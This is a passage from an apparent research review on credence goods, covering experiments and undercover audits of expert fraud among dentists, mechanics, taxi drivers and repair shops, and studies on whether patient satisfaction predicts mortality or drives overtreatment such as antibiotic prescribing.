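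Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), in *Serving Consumers in an Uncertain World*, built these conditions into a laboratory market with 576 students. A client's problem was large with probability 0.4, and a solution was worth 150 to her. The cheap treatment cost the expert 20 and always sold for 60. The expensive one cost 60 and sold for 80, 100 or 120, so its mark-up could be lower than, equal to or higher than the cheap one's. An expert who undertreated a client had to pay her 50 in compensation. Some experts received an exact diagnosis and others one that was right 70 per cent of the time. The rest chose how accurate their diagnosis would be, from an uninformative signal that was free to an exact diagnosis that cost 10. In half of the 24 rounds, clients paid a fixed premium of 80 and an insurer paid for the treatment.

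With these numbers, clients and experts together earned most if the expert followed his diagnosis. Experts did so in 77 per cent of cases when the diagnosis was exact and 70 per cent when it was not. Prices had a larger effect, with experts following the diagnosis in 84 per cent of cases when the cheap treatment had the higher mark-up, 73 per cent when mark-ups were equal and 64 per cent when the expensive treatment had the higher mark-up. Insurance lowered the overall rate from 76 to 72 per cent. An expert who was unsure of the diagnosis could again choose the expensive treatment to be safe, at no extra cost to an insured client.

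Experts also bought too little diagnostic accuracy. Certainty was worth its price of 10, but they chose it only 14 per cent of the time, and 18 per cent of the time they bought no accuracy. They bought none 21 per cent of the time when the client had insurance and 16 per cent when she did not. The client could see which treatment she got but not how carefully the expert had diagnosed her.

Insurance nevertheless increased the total gain by 5 to 9 percentage points, because about 98 per cent of insured clients visited an expert, compared with fewer than 90 per cent of uninsured ones. Balafoutas and colleagues conclude that the extra visits outweighed the worse treatment. This result depends partly on the numbers they chose for the experiment. Even if an expert ignores an exact diagnosis and gives everyone the expensive treatment, a visit creates about two thirds of the possible gain, while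 staying away creates none. Extra visits would be worth much less in a market where many clients need no treatment.

### What undercover visits found

In undercover visits, researchers observe professionals who do not know they are being studied. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review several such studies. In one, Gottschalk and colleagues sent the same patient, who needed no treatment, to 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 50 of them (27.8 per cent) recommended treatment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer class every such recommendation as fraud, although some dentists may have misread an X-ray or believe in treating early. But honest error alone does not easily explain why dentists recommended unnecessary treatment more often when the patient appeared to have a lower socioeconomic status.

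According to the review, more than half of the repairs in Schneider's 2012 study of undercover garage visits were unnecessary. An older US Department of Transportation estimate put the national share at about half. Habit may explain some of this. In a laboratory experiment, professional car mechanics provided unnecessary services more often than other participants, and the review suggests that they may have been applying rules of thumb from their training.

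Taxi drivers have less room for honest error. Researchers in Athens took 348 rides as passengers and compared each with the correct route and fare. About 45 per cent of drivers took at least a short detour. About 11 per cent overcharged for the distance they drove, by adding false surcharges or manipulating the meter.

The worst result in the review comes from India, where auditors asked insurance agents for advice on life insurance. Agents commonly recommended unsuitable products that paid them more commission, and as few as 5 per cent of recommendations were suitable. The agents' income came largely from the companies whose products they sold.

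All these studies measure the gap between what the client needed and what the expert recommended or provided, a gap that ordinary clients cannot see. They do not show whether an ordinary client would have been satisfied. The undercover patient knew that his teeth were healthy, so his opinion of the dentist would not be a good guide to a worried patient's. A tourist who reached the right hotel by a longer road may have been happy with the driver, but the researchers had no real tourists to survey.

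### Clients who know more, or seem to

The Athens researchers also varied how much the passenger seemed to know. Some passengers posed as locals, some said in Greek that they did not know the city, and some said so in English. Passengers who seemed not to know the city got detours about twice as long as apparent locals did. The English speakers, who also seemed not to know the Greek tariff system, were overcharged in 22 per cent of rides, compared with 6 per cent for the others. Drivers cheated mainly where they expected the passenger not to notice. Similarly, Indian insurance agents gave better advice to customers who seemed to understand the products, and Chinese doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to patients who showed some knowledge of them.

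The client's knowledge is less useful when it is vague. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) bought twelve identical refurbished laptops and loosened their memory modules, so that the machines beeped and would not start. Websites list two likely causes for such beeps, the memory modules and the main board, which is much more expensive to repair. A repair shop only had to open the laptop and push the modules back in. The researchers took laptops to 119 shops in five German cities, after sending each shop one of five versions of an email.

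Shops that received a plain request charged 38 euros on average. The average was 45 euros when the customer's email correctly guessed that the memory modules were to blame, and 47 when it let the shop go ahead without asking for up to 50 euros. Neither average is significantly different from 38. When the customer wrongly guessed that the main board was to blame, the average was 85 euros, or 67 without one bill for 450. When she let the shop go ahead for up to 200 euros, it was 87.

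The extra money did not pay for extra diagnostic work. In a later survey of 30 shops, 28 called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose, and 26 thought that a wrong guess would not, or probably would not, make the job longer. Instead, some shops billed for things the laptop did not need, in 10 of 46 cases after the wrong guess or the high limit and in 5 of 71 cases otherwise. This fits the laboratory evidence in Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review. Experts cheat a client more often when they can see that she has reason to expect a large problem, and clients with reason to expect a small one do better. An email about the main board suggests to the shop that the customer is already prepared for a large bill.

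The correct guess probably failed to help because the shop could still claim that a module was broken. A passenger who knows the way can recognise a detour, but a customer who suspects the memory modules still cannot tell whether she needs new ones. Since she does not know whether her guess is right, Kerschbamer and colleagues advise her not to mention it. Their experiment used a simple fault and guesses from a website, so a customer with a firm diagnosis might do better.

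### Second opinions and bills that someone else pays

Telling an expert about a second opinion made little difference in two studies that Kerschbamer and colleagues summarise, although the risk of being exposed by another expert should discourage cheating. In the Swiss study, the undercover patient told some of the dentists that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for an answer. Those dentists recommended unnecessary treatment slightly less often than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a German study of computer repairs, customers who said that they had already been to another shop did not get lower prices or more successful repairs. The shops may have assumed that a customer who had already visited one other shop was unlikely to try a third. Neither study tests whether clients gain from collecting several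 opinions and comparing them.

Experts respond more strongly to information about who will pay. In a second Athens study in Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review, drivers overcharged 37 per cent of passengers who said their employer would reimburse them, against 20 per cent of the others. In an Austrian study, computer shops charged about 70 euros on average for a repair, and over 80 per cent more when the customer mentioned that insurance would cover it. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and hours that nobody had worked. An insured customer may well be satisfied with the repair, because the computer works and someone else has paid.

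### Separating diagnosis from treatment

An expert who only diagnoses gains no sale from a false diagnosis, unless he has an arrangement with the treatment provider. In 1973, Darby and Karni suggested separating diagnosis from treatment. This adds little work when the two jobs have little in common, as with prescribing a drug and selling it, but much more in car repair or surgery, where finding the problem is a large part of the job.

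Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment by Greiner and colleagues in which participants played doctors and patients. When one doctor diagnosed and recommended treatment and another provided it, prices fell and overtreatment fell by 26 per cent. But undertreatment rose by 19 per cent, and the overall gain of 5 per cent was not statistically significant.

Experiments on doctors' pay show the same trade-off. Participants who earned a fee for every service tended to provide too many services, and those who earned a fixed amount per patient tended to provide too few. In one experiment, adding a bonus for good results did not stop fee-paid participants from overtreating, because unnecessary services cost patients money without harming their health.

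### Do better-rated shops treat clients better?

Online reviews let a client learn from other people's visits, but it is unclear how useful the reviews are if none of those people could judge the service. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory experiment in which public information about experts' past behaviour did not reliably reduce cheating, and Schneider found little evidence that mechanics in his study treated customers better to protect their reputation. Kerschbamer and colleagues knew of no earlier study of whether better-rated sellers of a credence good cheat less.

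The researchers therefore took laptops with the same fault to the 58 repair shops in Berlin that had at least three reviews on Google and Yelp. This time the customer made no guess and set no limit. All 58 shops repaired the laptop. Shops with an average rating below the median charged 60 euros, and those above it charged 43. The difference only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.05, in a test for a difference in the predicted direction only). However, the researchers had found the same pattern when they looked up the ratings of the shops from the earlier visits, and they based their prediction on it.

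Two assistants each read about 3,000 reviews to find out what reviewers had based their ratings on. The most common remarks were that the staff were friendly (36 per cent of reviews) and competent (33 per cent). About a quarter praised the price, and a quarter mentioned a successful repair. Complaints were rare but were most strongly correlated with the star rating, especially those about unfriendly staff and failed repairs. The researchers conclude that clients rate what they can observe, and that shops which do well on those things also tend to overcharge and overtreat less.

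Customers can see a shop's price even though they cannot tell whether it is justified, so cheap shops may get better ratings simply because they are cheap, which would explain part of the result. In both assistants' data, praise for a low price went with more stars. But in the earlier visits, the difference between well-rated and poorly rated shops was larger when the customer had guessed wrongly or set the high limit. A shop that is simply expensive would have no reason to raise its price further for those customers, so the ratings seem to contain some information about honesty too.

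Yelp uses software to pick out the reviews it considers reliable and marks the others as not recommended. The software recommended only 23 per cent of the Yelp reviews of the Berlin shops. Of the rejected reviews, 76 per cent gave five stars, against 54 per cent of the recommended ones. Shops with more positive recommended reviews charged less and shops with more negative ones charged more, but positive rejected reviews went with higher prices. One explanation is that some dishonest shops write their own praise or pay for it, though the study cannot show which reviews were fake. The analysis covered nine characteristics across only 58 shops, so some of these patterns could easily be due to chance.

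These ratings helped customers because friendly shops also tended to charge less. That link could weaken if shops trained their staff to be friendly to earn higher ratings, and a single round of visits cannot show whether it would last. The visits also used a laptop fault that nearly every shop could find immediately, so the shops differed only in what they charged. The results are therefore little help in judging whether ratings can lead a patient to a dentist who leaves healthy teeth alone.

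## Patient satisfaction and health outcomes in large cohorts

Repair shops keep no record of whether a customer needed the part she paid for. In medicine, deaths at least are recorded, whether or not patients noticed anything wrong with their care. Researchers can therefore ask a large group of patients, called a cohort, how good their care was, follow them for some years, and compare the death rates of satisfied and dissatisfied patients. The best-known study of this kind found that the most satisfied patients were more likely to die during the follow-up period.

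### The 2012 study

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which interviews a national sample of Americans over two years about their health, their medical care and its cost. The study covered 51,946 adults who took part between 2000 and 2007 and had seen a doctor or visited a clinic in the previous year. In their first year, they answered five questions from an early CAHPS survey, similar to those in the current survey for doctors' practices. Four were about communication, including how often doctors and other staff had spent enough time with the patient, and the fifth asked patients to rate all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers averaged the answers and divided the patients by score into four groups of roughly equal size. By AHRQ's definitions most of this score measures experience, but Fenton and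 colleagues call it satisfaction.

The researchers then adjusted for age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic diseases, self-rated health and how much care each person had used in the first year. In the second year, the most satisfied quarter of patients had 12 per cent higher odds of a hospital admission than the least satisfied quarter, and spent 8.8 per cent more on health care overall and 9.1 per cent more on prescription drugs. The most satisfied patients also had 8 per cent lower odds of visiting an emergency department, though this difference was of borderline significance. The spending gap was much smaller before adjustment, at less than 2 per cent, with averages of 4,729 dollars in the most satisfied quarter and 4,646 in the least satisfied.

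The researchers checked death records through the end of 2006 for the 36,428 people who joined by 2005. Over an average follow-up of 3.9 years, they found 1,396 deaths. The most satisfied quarter died at a rate 26 per cent higher than the least satisfied quarter (hazard ratio 1.26, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53), though the true increase could be as small as 5 per cent or as large as 53 per cent. Risk did not rise steadily with satisfaction. The two middle quarters had hazard ratios of 1.08 and 1.02, neither of which was statistically distinguishable from no difference.

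### Unnecessary care as the suspected cause

Fenton and colleagues suspected that discretionary care, meaning optional services with little or no medical benefit, could link higher satisfaction to worse health. Patients often ask for such services, doctors often agree, and patients who get what they asked for tend to be more satisfied. Every operation and drug carries some risk, so the care that satisfies a patient may also harm her. In the credence goods literature, this is overtreatment that the client approves of because she cannot tell that she did not need it.

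An earlier study supported the idea. Medicare patients in regions where doctors treated more intensively were more satisfied with some aspects of their care than similarly ill patients elsewhere, but they died at a higher rate and their care was no better. Hospital use also fitted the idea, as the most satisfied patients went to the emergency department less but were admitted to hospital more. Urgent admissions often begin in an emergency department, so some of the extra admissions may have been for elective treatment.

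Illness could also explain the link between satisfaction and mortality, since very sick patients depend more on their doctors, may be more grateful to them, and are more likely to die. Two of Fenton and colleagues' findings count against this. Satisfied patients reported better health, with 28 per cent of the most satisfied quarter calling theirs excellent, against 16 per cent of the least satisfied. The hazard ratio also rose, to 1.44 (1.10 to 1.88), when the researchers excluded everyone in poor self-rated health and everyone with three or more chronic diseases.

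Fenton and colleagues also raised objections to their own interpretation and urged caution. Some people may be inclined both to like their doctors and to seek extra care, whatever the doctors do. Satisfaction in one year may differ from satisfaction over many years, and patients could also differ in ways the survey did not cover. The researchers wanted to weaken the financial incentives for high scores but keep the surveys.

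The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. About 38 in every 1,000 patients died during the follow-up, so a 26 per cent higher rate means nine or ten extra deaths per 1,000. In the second year, about ten more patients per 1,000 entered hospital in the most satisfied quarter than in the least satisfied, or about 40 over the whole follow-up if the gap lasted. If those admissions caused the extra deaths, roughly one in four of the additional patients died as a result, which is hard to believe of elective treatment. The figure is about one in twenty at the bottom of the confidence interval. Drugs and outpatient procedures could have caused some of the deaths, but unnecessary care seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the main estimate.

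### Replies from other researchers

Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) published the first reply within months, in the same journal as the study. They asked in the subtitle of their letter, *Satisfied to Death*, whether the result was spurious, and gave several methodological reasons why patients with higher satisfaction scores might also have more admissions, higher spending and higher mortality.

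Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed the data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*. They used the 2000 to 2005 respondents to the same survey and the same death records, and left out people who died in the first year. Their coauthors included Anhang Price and Elliott, who helped to develop the CAHPS surveys.

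Researchers divided the deaths into amenable deaths, which good medical care can prevent, and deaths that it cannot. Patients with better overall experience scores were more likely to die of causes that medicine could not have prevented, but their scores were not significantly linked to amenable deaths. Of the five survey questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly associated with mortality.

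These findings suggest that patients with incurable illnesses got more of their doctors' time, appreciated it, and died of their illnesses. But they do not rule out Fenton's explanation. A list of amenable causes is meant to identify deaths from a lack of good care, and it may miss deaths from too much care. A woman who dies after a needless operation could be counted as an amenable death or not, depending on the cause her doctor writes on the death certificate. Amenable deaths are also only part of a fairly small total, so a real association among them could easily fall short of statistical significance.

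Xu, Buta and colleagues also found that more than half of the respondents moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year. If answers in consecutive years were unrelated, three quarters would have moved, so satisfaction is only somewhat stable. This makes it hard to assume that people in the most satisfied quartile kept receiving a particular kind of care for four years. But sorting people into the wrong groups at random usually makes an association look weaker than it is, so movement between quartiles is a poor explanation for a link that was found.

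### A larger sample

Most of the original team studied the question again with more data. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) used the same survey and the same five questions but extended the period to 2015, which gave them 92,952 adults. They counted only the 907 deaths that occurred during a person's two years in the survey, as reported by a relative or someone else who answered on the person's behalf. This shortened the time in which a patient's opinion of her care could change.

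Before adjustment, 1.1 per cent of the most satisfied quarter died, compared with 0.9 per cent of everyone else, but the most satisfied patients were about four years older. Once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, income, education and other social characteristics, the association disappeared, and the ratio for the most against the least satisfied quarter was 0.91 (0.73 to 1.14). When they also adjusted for self-rated health and scores from a short questionnaire on physical and mental health, the ratios against the least satisfied quarter were 1.28 for the second quarter, 1.43 for the third and 1.57 (1.25 to 1.98) for the most satisfied. Adding smoking, chronic conditions, use of care and spending left the last figure almost unchanged at 1.59.

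These figures are odds ratios, although the abstract labels them hazard ratios. The researchers used logistic regression, which compares the odds of having died by the end of the two years, while a hazard ratio compares death rates throughout the follow-up. The error makes little difference to the size of the effect, because when only about one person in a hundred dies, an odds ratio of 1.57 corresponds to a risk about 1.56 times as high.

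Jerant and colleagues took the result as an answer to critics who had said the 2012 study did not adjust enough for illness. If satisfied patients died more often because they were sicker, the association should have shrunk after adjustment for health. Instead, it grew. The new study is not fully independent of the old one, since six of its sixteen years are the same. But the researchers found no sign that the association differed between 2000–2005 and 2006–2015, so the later years lend the earlier result some support.

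*Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) suggested that being close to death might raise patients' satisfaction, rather than the reverse, because doctors pay more attention to patients who are dying. Jerant and colleagues replied that the most satisfied patients reported better health, even when the researchers left out those who died. This reply is weak because only 271 of the 24,357 people in the most satisfied quarter died, and the average health of the whole quarter is a poor guide to the health of those 271.

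The association also appeared only in women. In most of the sample, women were about half as likely to die as men of the same age and circumstances, but women in the most satisfied quarter did not have this advantage. Jerant and colleagues speculated that women who like their doctors may be more exposed to unnecessary care, since women see doctors more often. But they did not have this hypothesis beforehand, and they also tested age, race, education, income, self-rated health and period. One significant result among these tests could be due to chance, and they called for further study.

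### How adjusting for self-rated health can mislead

Self-rated health predicts death well, so it makes sense to adjust for it. In the second of the 2019 models, the odds of dying were more than four times as high for people who called their health poor as for those who called it excellent. Jerant and colleagues thought the adjustment revealed a hidden harm. They reasoned that satisfied patients were healthier and should have died less often than dissatisfied ones, but died about equally often, so something must have cancelled out their advantage.

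But the same adjustment can also create an association where none exists, because people's ratings of their own health depend partly on their temperament. Suppose that 3,000 cheerful people and 3,000 gloomy people are equally healthy. In each group 1,000 are strong, 1,000 are middling and 1,000 are frail, and over two years 2 of the strong, 10 of the middling and 30 of the frail die. The cheerful people are satisfied with their doctors and the gloomy ones are not, whatever the doctors do. Strong people call their health good and frail people call it poor, but among the middling, the cheerful say good and the gloomy say poor.

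| Temperament | Calls own health | People | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and satisfied | Good | 2,000 | 12 | 6 |
| Gloomy and dissatisfied | Good | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheerful and satisfied | Poor | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Gloomy and dissatisfied | Poor | 2,000 | 40 | 20 |

Each group has 42 deaths, so satisfaction is unrelated to mortality. Yet among people who describe their health in the same way, the satisfied ones die more often. On average, a cheerful person who says her health is good is sicker than a gloomy person who says so. Among people who call their health good, the satisfied ones die at three times the rate of the others, compared with one and a half times the rate among people who call it poor. The association in the 2012 study likewise grew stronger when the researchers removed people who rated their health as poor.

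Some of the survey evidence fits this account, since satisfaction is more strongly associated with mental than with physical health. In the 2012 data, a 10-point higher mental health score went with 53 per cent higher odds of being in the most satisfied quarter, compared with 33 per cent for the physical score. Fenton and colleagues thought that some patients might simply tend to be satisfied.

There is also evidence against it. The 2019 models included the mental health score, which should capture part of a person's temperament. The fullest model also included chronic conditions, prescriptions and hospital admissions, which depend less on a person's outlook. In the invented example, a good independent measure of health would remove the association, but in the real data these additions hardly changed it. They may not have been good measures, though. The count of chronic conditions, for instance,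 does not separate mild heart disease from severe, and it had no significant relation to mortality in that model. A better test would include admissions and diagnoses but leave out people's own ratings of their health, and none of the three models does that.

Adjusting for how healthy patients feel could also distort the results. If good care makes patients feel healthier, the adjustment removes some of the benefit of that care. This could hide an advantage for satisfied patients, but it would not by itself make them look worse off.

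### Studies in which better care went with better outcomes

The same survey gives a very different result when the questions are about what a medical practice offers. Jerant, Fenton and Franks published *Primary Care Attributes and Mortality* (2012) at almost the same time as *The Cost of Satisfaction*, which they also co-wrote. They scored 52,241 respondents from 2000 to 2005 on five yes-or-no questions about their usual place of care. The questions covered new health problems, preventive care, referrals, night and weekend hours, and whether staff listened to the patient and asked for her view when choosing between treatments. People with the highest possible score had a death rate 21 per cent lower than people with the lowest (hazard ratio 0.79, interval 0.64 to 0.98).

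People with no usual place of care, a fifth of the sample, got a score of zero. When the researchers left them out, the ratio stayed about the same (0.81) but was no longer significant. Health-conscious people may also be more likely to find a well-equipped practice and to live longer anyway.

In one of the two 2012 papers, the most satisfied patients reported better health than others but had higher mortality after adjustment. In the other, people with high scores for their practice reported worse health but had lower mortality after adjustment. In both, the group that reported better health had higher adjusted mortality. This pattern would be expected if self-reported health overstates real differences between the groups, but also if both results are correct.

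Most of the literature agrees with the more favourable paper. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013), in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*, reviewed 55 studies and counted 429 cases in which a better experience went with safer or more effective care, and 127 with no significant association. Only one of the 40 individual studies they assessed had found negative associations. Trinh, Fortier and Kain (2019), in *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, cite this as 77 per cent of studies showing a positive link, but 77 per cent is the share of associations, and a single study could contribute many of them.

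The review's strongest evidence is on whether patients follow advice. One meta-analysis it draws on found that good communication was associated with better adherence to treatment in 125 of 127 studies. A pleasant consultation could plausibly improve health this way, since patients who understand and trust their doctor are more likely to take their tablets. On health itself, positive results outnumbered the others by 61 to 36 for outcomes patients reported themselves, and by 29 to 11 for outcomes clinicians measured or took from medical records. The positive results included two studies of heart attacks. In one, patients who reported better care were more likely to be alive a year after leaving hospital. In the other, better patient experience was associated with fewer deaths in hospital and closer adherence to treatment guidelines.

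Technical quality is the part of care that patients are least able to judge, and the evidence on whether their ratings reflect it was mixed. Several studies found that ratings were associated with measures such as correct treatment of pneumonia or heart failure, but two that assessed medical records found no association. In one study, medical reviewers judged only 2 per cent of the errors that patients reported to be real clinical errors, and reclassified most of the others as misunderstandings or problems of behaviour or communication.

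Doyle and colleagues counted associations without comparing their strength, and they note that journals may be more likely to publish positive findings. They also counted adherence, self-rated health and survival as if they were equally good evidence. When a patient is pleased with her care and says she feels better, both reports may reflect the same contentment.

Comparisons between hospitals also mostly link higher satisfaction with better outcomes. According to Trinh and colleagues, one study found that patients at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores were less likely to die after surgery, including after a complication. Other studies found fewer readmissions among more satisfied patients, and lower costs. Over the 30 days covering a major operation such as a heart bypass or hip replacement, Medicare paid 2,698 dollars less per patient at highly rated hospitals, mainly because those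 patients needed less care after discharge. In Fenton's cohort, by contrast, more satisfied patients had higher costs. A study of 373 primary care sites found no significant association between satisfaction and clinical outcomes.

### Why hospitals and patients can give opposite answers

These results need not contradict one another, because the correlation between satisfaction and outcomes can have one sign across hospitals and the opposite sign across patients. Suppose a well-run hospital A and a poorly run hospital B each treat 1,000 patients who are equally ill on arrival.

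| | Satisfied patients | Deaths among them | Dissatisfied patients | Deaths among them | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 200 | 4 (2%) | 24 |
| Hospital B | 500 | 25 (5%) | 500 | 20 (4%) | 45 |

Of the two hospitals, the one with more satisfied patients has about half as many deaths. Within each hospital, however, satisfied patients are 25 per cent more likely to die than dissatisfied ones, perhaps because nurses give the sickest patients most attention. Across all 2,000 patients, the death rates are almost the same, at 3.5 per cent among the satisfied and 3.4 per cent among the dissatisfied. Jerant, Fenton and Franks warn against applying a result for groups to the individuals in them, a mistake statisticians call the ecologic fallacy. Applying a result for individuals to groups can go wrong in the same way.

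Studies that compare hospitals also average the scores of hundreds of patients at each one. Every large hospital has both cheerful and gloomy patients, so averaging mostly cancels out temperament and leaves something closer to a difference between hospitals. Studies that compare individuals keep all of those personal differences. A hospital's average score is therefore a better guide to its quality than one patient's score is to the quality of her care.

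A hospital that raises its satisfaction score will not necessarily save more lives. A well-funded hospital may have enough nurses, quiet rooms and experienced surgeons, but patients notice only the nurses and the rooms. Its score and survival rate are then correlated because both depend on money, much as Berlin's friendlier laptop shops also tended to be cheaper. If another hospital spends its budget on quieter rooms, its score may rise without any change in its surgery.

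Hospital studies are also better at detecting poorly performed treatment than unnecessary treatment. Patients usually notice a fall, an infection or a second operation, and can give the hospital a lower score for it. Such failures resemble undertreatment in the credence goods models. Mortality after surgery and readmission rates likewise measure how well a hospital carried out the treatment. None of these measures shows whether the patient needed the operation. A hospital that operates expertly on people who would have recovered without surgery could do very well on satisfaction, survival and readmissions.

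### Reviews and cohorts since 2020

Newer reviews have made the favourable findings less certain but have not reversed them. King, Ainley and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, looked for studies published between 2000 and 2023 and found 30, nearly all about hospital inpatients. In seven studies, better experience consistently went with better safety. Six found no association, and 17 had mixed results. No study found that patients had a worse experience where care was safer. But the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and none of the 30 studies was a randomised trial. They searched only one database. They also work for a charity that runs patient surveys for health services, which gave them an interest in finding a link, though their conclusion was cautious.

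Their review also shows how unclear the direction of cause can be. In one of the seven consistent studies, patients who had suffered at least one harmful event in hospital gave lower ratings to their doctors, their nurses and their care overall. The harm presumably came before the ratings, so this is good evidence that patients notice harm, but it does not suggest that pleasing patients would make a hospital safer. Other studies examined whether units with a better safety culture had more satisfied patients. King and colleagues think a general rating may be too crude to pick up what matters for safety, since it also reflects a patient's expectations. The six studies that found no association all used overall satisfaction, while two of the seven consistent ones concerned information and communication. The pattern is not strong, however, because the other five consistent studies also used overall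 satisfaction.

Addo, Mykletun and Olsen (2026), in *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective*, reviewed 220 studies of adult inpatients and found mostly positive relationships between experience and outcomes. But they counted patients' satisfaction and their views on safety and service quality among the outcomes. A finding that patients who report attentive nurses are also satisfied, for example, compares one opinion of a patient with another. And 144 of the studies were cross-sectional, so they measured everything at about the same time and could not show what came first. Addo and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and connect what they say with outcomes that do not depend on their opinion.

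Two cancer cohorts do link patients' reported experiences with mortality. In *Healthcare Experiences Are Associated with Colorectal Cancer Mortality*, researchers linked the records of 5,135 Medicare patients aged 65 or over to CAHPS surveys completed at least six months after diagnosis. Experience was associated with mortality only in some racial groups. *Racial and ethnic disparities in self-reported general and mental health status*, a study of cancer survivors, cites a lung cancer cohort in which White, Hispanic and Asian patients who reported better experiences with specialists were less likely to die. These differences between groups are hard to interpret because the smaller groups may contain too few deaths to show an association. In the colorectal cohort, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients each made up less than 10 per cent of the total.

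The most direct test of Fenton's suspicion examines whether unnecessary care satisfies patients, not whether it leads to deaths. If it does satisfy them, doctors who provide more of it should get better ratings. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* (2021) compared the patient panels of primary care doctors, meaning all the patients each doctor looks after. Panels that received more low-value care, defined as services with little expected benefit, did not give better ratings. Some differences were statistically significant, but they were very small and inconsistent in direction. The only sizeable one was that patients who received the most low-value care complained more about appointments running late, by about 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. The researchers suggest that overstretched practices may order wasteful tests because it takes less time than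 thinking a case through.

The study was correlational, and an average over a whole panel can hide individual patients who were delighted to get a scan they had asked for. Even so, its results weaken the idea that unnecessary care generally makes patients more satisfied. But they are not reassuring about overtreatment, because patients who received a great deal of useless care rated their doctors about as highly as those who received little, as one would expect if patients could not tell the difference.

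Trinh and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically assign patients to be satisfied or dissatisfied, so studies of this kind can only show associations. Even the association in the American survey cohorts is disputed, because it appears only when researchers compare people who describe their health similarly. No cohort has shown that doctors shorten patients' lives by trying to please them. The surveys recorded what patients thought of their doctors, what the care cost and who died, but not whether any doctor ordered a test or drug to get a good rating.

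## Whether ratings lead doctors to treat more

Fenton and colleagues suspected that some doctors earn high scores by agreeing to care that patients ask for but do not need. Their cohort study could not test this suspicion, which depends on four claims: that patients want services they do not need, that getting such a service raises the rating they give, that clinicians prescribe or order more because of the ratings, and that the extra service does harm.

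Most of the evidence concerns antibiotics and opioids. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for coughs, colds and sore throats, although viruses cause most of these infections and antibiotics do not work against viruses. Opioids, such as oxycodone, are strong painkillers that help after surgery or injury but can cause addiction and fatal overdoses.

### What patients want, and what doctors think they want

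In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome*, Coenen, Francis and colleagues (2013) studied adults who saw a GP or nurse about a cough in 13 European countries. Of the 2,690 patients in the analysis, 45 per cent expected antibiotics and 41 per cent hoped for them, but only 10 per cent asked. The share who hoped for antibiotics ranged from 13 per cent in Antwerp to 66 per cent in Cardiff. These patients had much the same symptoms at the first visit as the others, and they recovered at about the same speed whether or not they got the drug, so hoping for antibiotics was not a sign of needing them.

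Clinicians recognised only about half of the patients who hoped for antibiotics (538 of 1,091), and about a third of the patients they thought wanted antibiotics had not hoped for them. Yet prescribing followed the clinician's impression much more closely than the patient's hopes. After adjustment for symptoms, the odds of a prescription were 12 times as high when the clinician thought the patient wanted one, and 2.5 times as high when the patient had hoped for one. Some clinicians may have decided to prescribe first and then justified it by noting that the patient wanted the drug, which would inflate the 12-fold figure.

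Researchers have sent actors to see doctors to find out what happens when patients do ask. In a trial that Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues published in 2005, actors made 298 visits to 152 American doctors, who had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors. Some actors described major depression, for which an antidepressant is a reasonable treatment. Others described an adjustment disorder, which is milder distress after a stressful event, and for which there is little evidence that drugs help. Some asked for the antidepressant Paxil by name, some asked whether a medicine might help, and the rest asked for nothing. The table shows the percentage of visits that ended with an antidepressant prescription.

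| Condition the actor described | No request | Asked about medicine in general | Asked for Paxil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 31 | 76 | 53 |
| Adjustment disorder | 10 | 39 | 55 |

Requests led to overtreatment in the milder condition, but they also corrected undertreatment in the serious one, where fewer than a third of the actors who asked for nothing got a drug. In a similar experiment from 2014, McKinlay and colleagues showed doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with sciatica. About 20 per cent said they would prescribe oxycodone when he asked for it by name, compared with 1 per cent when he did not. These experiments are good evidence that doctors respond to requests, but they cannot show whether the doctors were thinking of ratings, the patient's disappointment, or the chance that the patient was right.

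### Antibiotics and patients' ratings

Cziner, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of patient beliefs regarding the need for antibiotics and prescribing outcomes*, analysed questionnaires from 2,710 visits to 32 American urgent-care centres. At the end of each visit, patients rated on five-point scales how strongly they had expected to need an antibiotic and how satisfied they were. Among adults who had not expected to need one, a prescription made no difference to satisfaction. Among those with medium or high expectations, patients with a prescription were more satisfied than those without, and the gap widened as expectations rose. The 431 children's visits showed a similar pattern that was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were too few.

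Patients asked after a visit whether they expected a prescription may wrongly remember expecting one because they got it. Cziner and colleagues shifted the expectation scores to allow for this and got the same result. They had no information on how ill the patients were.

In the European cough study, 95 per cent of the patients who rated their consultation were satisfied. Expecting an antibiotic or asking for one made no significant difference to satisfaction. Only patients who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied without them. Their odds of being satisfied were 0.39 times those of patients who neither hoped for antibiotics nor got them (interval 0.17 to 0.90).

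That comparison is between two kinds of patient, so it doesn't show whether a prescription would have pleased those who hoped for one. The same statistical model gives an odds ratio of 0.28 for getting an antibiotic, which is multiplied by 3.74 for patients who had hoped for one. The result is about 1.05, so these patients seem to have been about equally satisfied with and without the drug. The calculation is rough, since only 123 patients were dissatisfied and the published table omits some terms of the model. People who hope for antibiotics may simply be harder to please.

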